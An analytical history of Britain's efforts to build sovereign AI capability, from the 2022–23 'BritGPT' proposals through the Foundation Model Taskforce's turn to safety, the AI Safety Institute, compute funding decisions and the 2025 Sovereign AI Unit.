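# From BritGPT to the UK Sovereign AI Unit: Britain's attempts to build its own AI capability

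## The calls for a British language model in 2022 and 2023

"BritGPT" is the informal name for a national AI language model that advisers and think tanks urged the UK government to back in late 2022 and 2023. The government responded in April 2023 with the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which shifted its focus to safety. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The work of building British capability remained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and did not have a dedicated body again until 2025, when the Sovereign AI Unit was set up with up to £500 million.

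A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. It works by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from its training text and the user's instructions. *Generative AI*, a University of Cambridge policy brief, reports that the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 included a 45-terabyte archive of the web, 11,000 books and the whole of Wikipedia (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023). LLMs belong to the wider category of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other developers can adapt to many tasks. For example, Harvey, a research and drafting tool for lawyers, runs on OpenAI's models.

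Compute means the specialised chips and computer time needed to train and run such models. In 2023 one suitable Nvidia chip cost about $10,000 and a foundation model needed thousands of them, so the chips alone cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers could also rent computer time from a cloud provider.

Sovereign capability is a state's ability to build, run or control a technology without depending on foreign firms. Girolami and Wooldridge (2023) were senior figures at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, when they wrote *A sovereign AI capability for the UK*. They noted that, on the strictest reading, Britain would control the whole supply chain, which it cannot do because it has no factory able to make the chips. Any looser reading is a compromise, and much of the confusion in 2022 and 2023 arose because people used "sovereign" for different compromises.

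### The AI Council's memo

The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, drafted its case in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, the council's paper, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), cites the older GPT-3 as its example of progress and never mentions ChatGPT.

The Council first argued that American and Chinese companies led the investment, that Britain was already behind, and that without action the government risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". British start-ups lacked the long-term capital available in the United States, and academics lacked compute. The Council also thought that other AI methods do well when many groups work on them separately, whereas an LLM needs a critical mass of money and expertise. Its case for the state to bring people together, and not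 just provide more funding, depends on that premise. The Council rejected the cheaper option of relying on open-source models because they lagged behind the best systems and it expected them to develop more slowly than an adversary's.

The Council also argued for a sovereign model on security grounds. It said hostile states were probably already using LLMs to spread disinformation and to draw British and allied personnel into conversation online. It warned that within two to five years LLMs might scan software for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them, or search the whole web to identify undercover agents. If so, it argued, access to a cutting-edge sovereign model would matter a great deal to a country's defence.

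The threats were worth planning for, but the prospect of hostile states using LLMs does little to show that Britain must own one. A defender needs access to a good model, and ownership matters only if that access can fail. The Council gave no case in which it had. In 2026, the US government placed export controls on the American developer Anthropic, and users worldwide briefly lost access to its most capable models. The controls were lifted, but the New Statesman treats the episode as a warning about dependence on American firms, and it supports the Council's worry better than anything in the memo.

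The AI Council proposed using the government's own spending as a remedy. It said departments should become early and sophisticated customers for LLMs, and develop programmes around their operational needs, including defence, with specialist companies that were "British founded, headquartered and owned". It argued that these contracts would attract private investment. The Council also passed on research suggestions from the Turing's consultations: a large compute resource, work on the core computer science of LLMs, a doctoral training centre and some way of involving start-ups.

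The procurement idea remains relevant. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, says that when a state funds research at home but its public bodies buy abroad, the country develops world-class capabilities for overseas businesses, and public spending deepens the dependence that the policy was meant to reduce.

The Council's recommendation is surprisingly mild given the argument that precedes it. It asked the government to work with industry and academia to examine the options for a national capability, set out the risks of doing nothing and draw up a plan. It did not specify a budget, the type or size of model, who would build it or by when. Yet elsewhere the memo refers to "the creation of a national and sovereign LLM", in the singular. A minister could justifiably have read the memo as a request for either a single British model or a stronger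 British industry.

### The hearing of 22 February 2023

The argument reached Parliament when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence on the governance of AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT and a member of the AI Council, said the Council had written to the government to suggest a national investment in LLMs. "Sorry, in what?" asked Aaron Bell, the MP in the chair. The exchange gives an idea of how new the subject was in Westminster.

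Joseph said the large American and Chinese technology companies had been in an arms race for a decade or more. Britain still ranked third in the world for AI, he said, but could fall behind and be exposed in areas such as cyber-security and healthcare. He did not mention a sum or describe a model. Invited to make one request of the government, he asked it to let British companies and sovereign capability develop, since otherwise "we will have handed over control in a very significant way".

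Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who also sat on the Council, told MPs that Britain was "not going to compete with companies like Google and Microsoft". She said it still absolutely needed a sovereign LLM capability, or it would end up in the same position as with cloud computing. She differed from Joseph on what the state should supply, saying that the money was already "out there" and that the government's part was to get behind the effort.

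Her best-known example was the National Health Service. Hall argued that ChatGPT made mistakes because it drew on the whole internet, while a similar system applied to NHS data, which people could trust, would be very powerful. She added that Britain should hesitate to rely on foreign technology for it. The example combines an argument about the quality of the data with one about who controls the system. Health records alone would hardly teach a model general language. A developer would more plausibly take a foundation model trained on web text and fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular purpose, and the model could keep the faults of the web text. The records have faults too, and when the MP Dawn Butler asked about AI amplifying biases that already exist in the NHS, Hall said she was very concerned. These objections don't affect the argument about control, which concerns who should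 hold a system that has learned from the nation's medical records.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, wanted university groups to be able to "kick the tyres on these systems" as hard as the companies could. Such independent scrutiny would require machines and access more than a British model. In the 1980s, when Britain funded its Alvey research programme in response to Japan's computing plans, it had computer makers such as ICL and Marconi. By 2023 academics struggled to get the compute that modern AI needs, and nobody had organised their access to it systematically.

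In the same session, Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK objected. He suggested that MPs look at the values of the companies developing AI and regulate how people use it, which would let them "worry less about where it is developed". Microsoft had an obvious interest in this approach, having just made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The approach is still reasonable for harms that come from misuse, but regulating the use of AI in Britain cannot make a foreign company keep supplying it.

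No witness said "BritGPT", and the word is also absent from Tech Monitor's report of the same day, which referred to a "home-grown UK large language model". A later Tech Monitor article credited Joseph with urging the country to build and train "a BritGPT", but the transcript does not support this. The label came from the press and was slightly misleading, because it suggests a single product, a British ChatGPT, whereas Joseph had asked for investment.

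### What the think tanks asked for

On the day of the hearing, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published more definite proposals in *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023). They wanted the government to procure general-purpose AI systems for public services, at first with a consortium of British firms, and to set up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and on DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. The state would also expand its supercomputing and reserve part of it for sovereign LLMs. They did not say how much the AI proposal would cost. They warned that the government might have only a few months to help British firms and the public sector catch up. Britain then had 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy.

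Labour for the Long Term, a group that develops long-range policy for the Labour Party, began with a smaller proposal. In its *Submissions to the 2023 National Policy Forum* (March 2023), it asked the party to commit to a "compute fund" that would give researchers and civil society organisations free or subsidised computing. Unions and academics could use it to audit commercial AI, and small firms and cooperatives could use it to build competing tools. The group gave no cost for this proposal either. Two months later, it published its £11 billion plan, 110 times the sum the government had just given the Taskforce.

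In June, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) estimated in the second Blair–Hague report, *A New National Purpose*, that the government was investing £200 million to £300 million a year in AI. DeepMind alone, they noted, had been spending about £1 billion a year. They calculated that, on existing plans, the British state would have in 2026 roughly the compute that OpenAI had needed to train its GPT-4 model in 2022, and that many different users would have to share it. They called for a tenfold larger increase in compute and for new money on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway. They thought the government would do better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter globally.

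Within four months, the Blair–Hague project had also changed the purpose of its proposed public laboratory from building AI systems to examining them. The laboratory it proposed in June 2023, under the working name Sentinel, would test advanced AI and find ways to control it, keeping up with the frontier without pushing it forward. "Sovereign capability" now included the expertise a state needs to regulate models built by others. The project also wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, on the ground that official advisers had missed LLMs until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The Council's memo is weak evidence against that criticism because it was written in the month after ChatGPT appeared.

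### Four different things to buy

A British frontier model, one that could stand beside the most capable systems in the world, is what the name BritGPT suggests. Girolami and Wooldridge worked out what building an equivalent of ChatGPT from scratch would involve:

- about 100 highly paid researchers and developers, whom it would take a year to recruit at best and more realistically two to three;
- computers, with a wait of 6 to 18 months even if money were no obstacle;
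- suitable data, which would take at least a year and probably two to gather and check;
- months of training, with no certainty that the first attempt would work.

Some of this work could run in parallel, so they estimated that a first model would take at least 18 months from launch, and probably much longer. The cost would exceed the Taskforce's £100 million, but Britain would own the technology outright and could license it to others. The project might fail, or produce a model well behind the state of the art, though even then the country would keep the people it had trained.

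A model for public services is a more modest purchase, closer to Hall's NHS example, and need not beat Google's best. Girolami and Wooldridge sketched an arrangement in which a trusted company would bring its software, the government would provide the data and the specification, and the model would run in secure British data centres. They thought £100 million could probably cover it. Sensitive data would stay in the country, which answers one of the most common worries, but the company would still own the code and Britain would depend on it for the next version. Licensing a finished product would be safer still and would give departments polished tools at once, but Girolami and Wooldridge doubted that anyone could call it sovereign.

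The Council's procurement plan and Joseph's request focused mainly on British-owned firms. Buying from them builds on existing companies, and some of the return comes back to the taxpayer. But successful companies often get sold. In January 2023 the German company BioNTech agreed to buy InstaDeep, an AI start-up that had moved to London from Tunisia, in a £562 million deal. Blair and Hague saw the sale as part of the erosion of Britain's sovereign capability. At the hearing on the day they published, Joseph cited a BioNTech investment of "over half a billion" in a British AI start-up, apparently the same deal, as a sign of national strength. Both readings make sense, depending on whether the goal is a lively industry or control over it. Girolami and Wooldridge concluded that a sovereign capability would need either to be protected from takeover or to be based mainly in the public sector.

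Domestic compute stays useful whichever model turns out best, and it serves Shadbolt's researchers, public bodies and start-ups alike. The government accepted this part of the case first, pledging £900 million in March 2023. Britain would still depend on chips from abroad, however, and would need people who can train models on a supercomputer. Buildings and electricity are further obstacles. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, a later paper on AI infrastructure, blames the energy system, regulation and planning rules for keeping data-centre investment out of Britain.

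### The case against a national model

Glenster and Gilbert made the fullest contemporary case against a British language model in October 2023. They called the hope of leading the world in foundation models "unrealistic" given the capital and compute required. Analysts put the cost of running ChatGPT at $40 million a month, or $480 million a year, while OpenAI expected revenue of only $200 million for 2023. Venture capital and the big technology companies were covering the gap, and a British public project would have had to match that funding. Companies that built applications on other people's models faced less risk, because their costs rose and fell with use and they could switch supplier. Glenster and Gilbert therefore recommended that Britain aim to lead in applying generative AI, offer tax incentives to firms that adopt it, and lobby the cloud companies to put clusters of AI chips in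 the UK.

This objection is hard to answer if the £100 million was meant to buy a frontier model. The Blair–Hague report in June supports it, since it took £1 billion a year as the standard for a serious laboratory. Hall had also conceded, unprompted, that Britain would not win a race with Google and Microsoft.

This argument is weaker against the other three purchases, partly for a reason found in the brief itself. Glenster and Gilbert expected a few dominant providers to emerge and then raise their prices. If that happened, application companies would lose some of the freedom to switch supplier that makes their business comfortable, just as the rest of the economy came to rely on applications. Chips kept in Britain but owned by an American cloud company would not help much either. Glenster and Gilbert's strategy probably offered the better return on public money in 2023, but it did not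 reduce the dependence that worried the Council.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that British policy has pursued success as others define it without saying what a domestic AI sector is for. The calls of 2022 and 2023 are open to the same criticism. It applies least to the public-service version, which at least specifies who would use the model and for what.

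The disagreement continued after 2023. A House of Lords committee recommended work on a sovereign LLM capability in February 2024, as The Stack reported. The Tony Blair Institute had published the February 2023 call for sovereign general-purpose systems, but its later paper *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* opposes a British ChatGPT and proposes an open-source laboratory that would grow out of the government's in-house AI team. This is the kind of model the AI Council had dismissed as too slow. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain pool its needs with allies, on the grounds that "rickety national silos of technology would be a disaster".

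## The Foundation Model Taskforce and its turn to safety in 2023

On 24 April 2023, two months after the Commons hearing, the government responded to calls for a British language model with £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described "sovereign" national capabilities that public services could use, but did not promise a BritGPT. The money would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" to create opportunities for British innovation, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The Taskforce would also help steer about £900 million of computing money towards British work on foundation models. Of the proposals advisers had made that winter, the plan was closest to the AI Council's idea of using the state as a customer.

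### Four announcements

Safety was part of the plan from the start. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in April that "the greatest capability we can develop is in the safety and reliability" of foundation models, and that the Taskforce would prioritise this. She argued that businesses and the public would use AI confidently only if they trusted it. Safety in this sense is a quality of a good product, and it fits with a plan to put AI into public services.

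On 18 June 2023 the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, as chair of the Taskforce. In its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government called safety research before that autumn's global summit "a key focus" for the coming months, and asked the Taskforce to study the risks of AI and inform work on international safety standards. The release still listed building "UK capabilities in foundation models", but not sovereignty, procurement or the pilots. However, a press release about an appointment need not list everything, and "a key focus" leaves room for others.

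On 7 September the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained the change in its *First progress report* (2023), saying that an AI system that writes software well could increase the threat of cyber-attacks, and one that models biology well could increase biological threats. He described the Prime Minister's mission as building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", and did not mention British industry. But the older aims were still official policy. On 19 September, in the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the Taskforce's teams would develop safety research, "strengthen UK AI capability" and "deliver public sector use cases".

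DSIT separated the Taskforce's safety work from its other functions on 2 November, the last day of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Under DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The other core parts of the Taskforce's mission, which DSIT listed as finding new ways for public bodies to use AI and "strengthening the UK's capabilities in AI", would "remain in DSIT as policy functions".

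The word "remain" is a little misleading, because the Taskforce had always sat inside DSIT, and so did AISI. Hogarth, the research team, the advisory board and the £100 million all went with the institute, while the capability work stayed in the department without them. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the institute to a Lords committee the same day but did not mention the functions left behind. In the trade press, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported the split directly under its headline.

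### The vaccine model and the chair's investments

The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. An outsider with business experience would chair the new body and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. It would also have delegated authority, which Tech Monitor described as the power to make decisions and investments faster than government otherwise could.

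That authority had limits. Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", but it acknowledged that its spending went through the usual Treasury controls and that DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's top official, was accountable for the money. Its connection to Downing Street probably mattered more. Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director, and Number 10's data science team helped provide its computing.

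The comparison with vaccines is also flawed because the Vaccine Taskforce knew what it had to buy. In April 2023 ministers had not decided whether they wanted a frontier model, a model for public services, stronger British firms or more domestic compute, and speed does little to help with that choice. Testing models for dangerous abilities, however, was a clearly defined task that a small team could start immediately.

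Appointing a chair from the industry also created conflicts of interest. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Anthropic was a clear conflict because the Taskforce was going to test its models. Hogarth, who was unpaid as chair, sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the scope whose chief executive had welcomed the Taskforce in the April press release. The sales used June 2023 prices, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions where he had a financial interest. He also agreed to stay out of decisions about companies within the institute's scope at Plural, the venture capital fund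 where he remained a partner.

The terms were strict, but at first Parliament had to take them on trust. When a Lords committee asked for details, Munby (2023), then DSIT's permanent secretary, replied that the agreement she and Hogarth had signed was commercially sensitive and should stay private. That December she told MPs that she had gone through every line of the portfolio with Hogarth (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). When the MP Rebecca Long Bailey said, "We just have to take your word for it", Munby agreed that this was how the process usually worked.

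### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Hogarth told a House of Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government that companies would not be left to judge their own safety. When he arrived, DSIT employed one researcher with a background in machine learning. After 11 weeks the Taskforce had ten people with expertise in frontier AI, and most of the money spent so far had gone on recruiting them. Baroness Harding remarked that £100 million could pay for many such experts.

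Hogarth answered that private firms offered such people ten times as much. The arithmetic still supported Harding. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) gave a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. Paying 60 of them £200,000 each would have cost £12 million a year, about a quarter of a budget that averaged £50 million. Computing and outside partners also cost money, but salaries alone cannot explain why so little of the April programme appeared.

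Harding also asked whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than create opportunities. "No, not at all," Hogarth said. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said that people working at the frontier had pointed to risks in cyber-security and biosecurity, that delay could do serious harm, and that start-ups had taught him that those who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done. He was not sceptical about sovereignty, and himself asked whether officials should put sensitive taxpayer data into a system run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or into one controlled by the British government. Seven weeks later, however, DSIT removed the second step in his sequence, creating opportunities, from the Taskforce's work.

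Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, wanted the government to spend now on open models, which developers publish so that others can adapt them. His company makes such models, so he had an interest, but his examples were good. France had put €40 million into open-source development since the Taskforce began, alongside €500 million for wider work on language models. Abu Dhabi had paid for an open model, released the week before, that rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Stability AI had fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 2 model within days, and the result was for a time the best-performing open language model. A hospital or department could also fine-tune an open model and keep its data in-house, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

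The AI Council had dismissed open models nine months earlier because they lagged behind the best systems. They still lagged, but many public services don't need the best system. Hogarth replied that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that criminals had already adapted open image generators to make child abuse images. These dangers are a reason to test open models before developers publish them, but a weak reason for the government not to run an already public model on its own computers.

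Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former member of the AI Council, supported the Taskforce but doubted its centralised structure. A central group takes in deep technical expertise quickly, he said, but "really struggles to distribute that expertise within the wider organisation". At Amazon, where he had worked, specialists sat close to the teams responsible for each problem. He had chaired a group that fed ideas to the Taskforce, some of which involved working alongside staff in government call centres. He also wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

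Lawrence's doubts apply much more to the April aims than to safety testing. The Taskforce's structure was sensible for testing, which it kept, but poor for the April aims, which it gave up. A few researchers can test a model in one office, whereas a chatbot for a call centre has to suit the people who answer the phones.

### Why safety came first

The summit deadline is the best-documented explanation. Hogarth told the Lords that he was trying to be ready for the summit, which was seven weeks away. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, called the summit "an important test for us" in the November session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The deadline explains the order of work, but not why the government made the safety team permanent after the summit.

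Matt Clifford, an investor who represented the Prime Minister at the summit and later wrote the government's 2025 AI plan, gave more useful evidence on that point at the same session. By his account, Rishi Sunak thought that summer that existing systems had surprised their makers, that far more powerful ones would follow in 2024, and that nobody could predict what they would be able to do. Sunak also thought companies could not test properly for threats to national security because they lacked the secret knowledge needed. On this view, the state needed its own testers, whatever it did about British industry.

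Hogarth's views on AI fit the taskforce's turn to safety, but no document shows that they caused it. He told peers that companies and countries were racing to build very powerful systems, and that investment in firms seeking super-intelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. On his appointment he had called AI safety under-resourced. He was probably not the main cause of the turn, since Donelan had named safety as the priority in April and the summit was already scheduled when he took the job. By his own account, Sunak told him to build a research team that could work out the right guardrails. It seems likelier that ministers chose him because he shared their concern.

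The AI companies made the safety work possible by offering access to their models, which the UK government announced along with Hogarth's appointment. This let the state study frontier models without building its own. Clifford said in November that three leading labs had agreed to give access over the summer. The government would see each model in the form the public would get, without its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the labs would not use the government's test questions in later versions. He did not present the offer as a reason for the turn to safety. The arrangement also brought back, in a new form, the dependence on foreign firms that had worried the AI Council. At the summit nine companies agreed to testing before release, but the agreement was voluntary, and Clifford conceded that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

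The remaining explanation is the cost of competing. The arithmetic supports it strongly, but there is almost no mention of it in the documents. Brooks told the Lords that GPT-4 had cost "something like $100 million" to train and develop. At the time, the pound was worth about $1.25, so the Taskforce's £100 million came to $125 million, enough in theory to pay for one GPT-4 with $25 million left over. Clifford had heard a lower figure of $60 million, which would have left $65 million.

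In practice the sum would have bought much less. Mian told MPs that it covered two financial years (Lawrence had said five), and it had to pay for everything else the Taskforce did. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. A British team that started in April 2023 and took 18 months, the minimum according to Girolami and Wooldridge, would have matched that model in October 2024. Clifford expected the next generation, due in 2024, to have had 10 to 100 times GPT-4's investment, or $600 million to $6 billion based on his figure for GPT-4. The whole Taskforce budget was between 2 and 21 per cent of that.

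Ministers may well have made this calculation, but they did not give it as their reason. When MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in December whether the spending on compute was a step towards a sovereign LLM, Donelan told them it was not. She said the priority was to use AI well in public services, and she did not mention cost. Nor would cost have ruled out cheaper options such as adapting open models to public services, as Brooks proposed. £100 million was plenty for that, though too little to build a British rival to OpenAI.

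### The pilots, the money and the institute

The six months allowed for the first pilots ended on 24 October 2023. Neither the Taskforce's first progress report nor DSIT's November paper mentions a pilot. By December Donelan was referring MPs to a different body, an incubator for AI in public services that the Cabinet Office had set up with Number 10. The Taskforce did help with one piece of British capability. Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) lists its support for DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of the new AI Research Resource. AISI then received priority access to that network, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed.

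In April, ministers announced the £100 million for infrastructure and procurement. In November, DSIT counted the same sum as safety spending and cited it as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. DSIT also promised to keep AISI's annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show a continuing need. DSIT's paper gave no funding figure for the two functions that stayed in the department.

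The institute has kept much the same role despite its change of name. It evaluates advanced models, researches safety and shares its findings, but it does not regulate models or certify them as safe. It had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, when the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced its first published test results, which showed that even basic tricks could get past the safeguards of publicly available models. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers gave it a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and said it would not focus on bias, one of its original subjects. That June's spending review gave the institute £240 million and the new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million,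 according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, somewhat more in cash terms than the Taskforce's yearly average. The AI Security Institute describes its current work as testing leading models before release, informing British and allied policymakers, and research, including more than £15 million in grants. It moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026 and is separate from the AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which ministers launched that year in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

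## How capability-building got a new mandate and budget, 2023 to 2025

When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the work of "strengthening the UK's capabilities in AI" stayed in DSIT as a policy function. The clearest evidence of it is the job title of an official, Sam Cannicott, who introduced himself to peers on 28 November as "deputy director for AI capability", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The witness list in the same transcript gives his title as deputy director of "AI Enablers and Institutions". No budget, headcount or programme for the function has been found, though it may have had all three, and the government was paying for related work, such as the £100 million BridgeAI scheme to help industry adopt AI. The safety institute, by contrast, had a published budget of £35.5 million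 for that financial year.

The function had also lost its main outside advocates, since the government had disbanded the AI Council by that summer. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the members' terms had ended and that a body that met quarterly was too slow for the subject. He did not criticise their advice. Wendy Hall, a former member, had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October that no independent board was now raising the subject with ministers. As she remembered it, the Taskforce had begun by asking whether Britain should develop its own LLM capability. "We still need to revisit that," she said.

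Camrose saw the advantages of a sovereign model "in principle", but wanted to see what the next generation of models could do. He said public spending on compute would let the government choose "at some future point" to acquire one. In December Donelan told MPs that the same spending was not a step towards a sovereign LLM. The two statements are only just compatible, as ministers were funding the option of a sovereign model with no plan to use it.

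### The Lords committee's proposal

In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Its argument was partly about safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told the committee that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models, so a country that builds no models may end up short of safety testers too.

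The committee considered three ways for the government to get a model for its own use. Buying a commercial product would be quick and cheap, but officials would have little oversight of its safeguards, its biases or its handling of their data, and would depend on the supplier. Building one from scratch would give them more control, but would require the kind of expensive research project that the committee thought government does badly. The middle option was to commission a developer to train a model to the government's standards, then run it under licence on secure government computers. Departments could fine-tune smaller versions on their own data. The committee rejected the first two options and recommended that the government explore acquiring a sovereign capability, probably through the third.

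This middle route closely resembles the public-service arrangement that Girolami and Wooldridge sketched in 2023, which is unsurprising, since Wooldridge was the inquiry's specialist adviser. Both depend on the developer for the next version, which is a weakness. The committee left out a fourth option, adapting an open model, although Ben Brooks of Stability AI had recommended open models to it the previous September.

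Donelan (2024) replied in April that the market for LLM tools was immature and changing quickly, so it was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible, to develop a sovereign LLM" at that stage. She also mentioned the cost of the infrastructure and said the government was working to improve open models for its own use. The state of the market was a fair reason to delay a purchase, because a model commissioned in spring 2024 could easily have looked dated on delivery, but a poor reason not to study the options. The committee had asked only for such a study and had itself advised against developing a model from scratch. Donelan defended the government's overall balance by listing its investments in AI. Stowell (2024), the committee's chair, answered that ministers had conceived many of these initiatives before their shift to safety.

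### Tarassenko's objection

Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford machine-learning researcher who had recently joined the Lords, criticised the proposal on different grounds. In the House of Lords debate *Science and Technology* (2024) on 31 October, he called it "pointless" to compete with the big American companies in training models the size of GPT-4 or Gemini, because the cost would be prohibitive. He wanted the government to back British companies building medium-sized models and to give them privileged access to public data. The Stack's headline overstated his criticism by applying "pointless" to the whole plan for a British LLM.

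He was right about the cost, but the committee had not proposed such a contest. Three weeks later, in the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), he himself called for a "sovereign AI capability". He had in mind a suite of models trained on linked NHS records, scans and test results with patients' identities removed. One of them, DrugGPT, was already in development and would suggest a diagnosis to a GP, recommend a drug and dose, and flag interactions with the patient's other medicines. NHS staff would use the models for free, while academics and companies would pay. He expected the income to cover the costs within five years.

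This is a more detailed version of the NHS model that Hall had described to MPs in 2023. Tarassenko also proposed adding medical textbooks, research papers and trusted websites to the training data, so the models would not have to learn language from health records alone. He gave no figures for the initial investment or the fees, so nobody could check the five-year claim. He declared an interest as a director of a company that applies AI to healthcare.

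Patrick Vallance, the science minister in the new Labour government, did not address the "pointless" remark when he answered the October debate. In November he told the House of Lords that building models on specific, trusted British data was a "crucial" opportunity, but did not promise to fund any. He also said that the government should be an influential customer for British AI firms, which was the AI Council's main proposal two years earlier.

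### The compute money

All of these plans except buying a finished product needed computers, and the public money for computers was less secure than it looked.

| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Conservative government pledges an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) | £900 million |
| November 2023 | It promises to expand the AIRR | £500 million |
| August 2024 | Labour shelves the exascale machine, planned for Edinburgh, and the AIRR expansion | £800 million and £500 million |
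| January 2025 | Labour commits to expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030 | none given |
| June 2025 | Labour funds a new Edinburgh supercomputer and the AIRR expansion | up to £750 million and about £1 billion |

In her April 2024 letter, Donelan counted £1.5 billion of compute among the sums the government had "invested" in AI. The compute section of the attached response described the same £1.5 billion as "committed" during 2023, and said £300 million had been invested in the first AIRR machines, in Bristol and Cambridge. The difference became important in August, when Labour cancelled the Edinburgh project. Vallance told the House of Lords that the project "was not funded at the time we took over". If he was right, Labour cancelled a plan that had been announced but not funded. Stowell replied in the November debate that people see such commitments as a sign of a country's ambition, and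 that cancelling them sends a confusing message.

Most of the criticism concerned the exascale computer in Edinburgh. Exascale computers perform a quintillion calculations a second, and scientists use them mainly for precise simulations of things like the climate. Vallance rightly warned peers not to confuse this with AI compute. The loss of £500 million for the AIRR got much less attention but was more serious for anyone hoping to train a British model.

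A rough calculation shows what the cut meant. Vallance said that Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, would have more than 5,500 Nvidia chips. Running day and night, they would together supply about 132,000 GPU hours a day (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours, on chips of the same generation, to train the largest of the Llama 3.1 models it released in July 2024. Isambard-AI would have needed about 235 days to do the same, with no other users and no failed attempts. A network twenty times larger could in theory do it in 12 days and still have room for researchers and start-ups.

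The alternative was to rent computing power from a cloud provider. The research group Epoch told the Lords inquiry that renting enough to train a model might cost $40 million to $100 million, compared with $300 million to $600 million to build and maintain the infrastructure. But it may not have been possible to rent so much at once, and the largest cloud companies are American. Public compute made a sovereign model possible, but building one would still be expensive. Even the full £1.5 billion was less than the £2.5 billion Microsoft alone planned to spend on British data centres over three years.

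The 2025 settlement provided about £1.75 billion, more than the £1.3 billion Labour had cut. The Edinburgh supercomputer got slightly less than before and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) about twice as much, so a larger share went to AI. The cut still caused a ten-month delay, in a field where Donelan had thought the market was moving too fast to commission a model.

### Clifford's Action Plan

The commitment to a twentyfold expansion came from the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which Matt Clifford wrote and the government published on 13 January 2025. In 2023 Clifford had been Rishi Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, and he also chaired ARIA, the state's agency for high-risk research. Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked him for the plan in July 2024, within weeks of the election. Clifford became Keir Starmer's adviser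 on AI opportunities when the plan came out, and left the post that summer. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, so he knew the businesses he wanted the state to help and had an interest in their success.

The last of Clifford's 50 recommendations was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, charged with "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". He argued that Britain should make AI as well as use it. If AI becomes as important as he expected, the countries whose companies are at the frontier will get most of the income and most of the influence over the systems' values and safety. He did not think the market would produce such British companies unaided, so he wanted the state to be as active as Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board had been in the 1960s.

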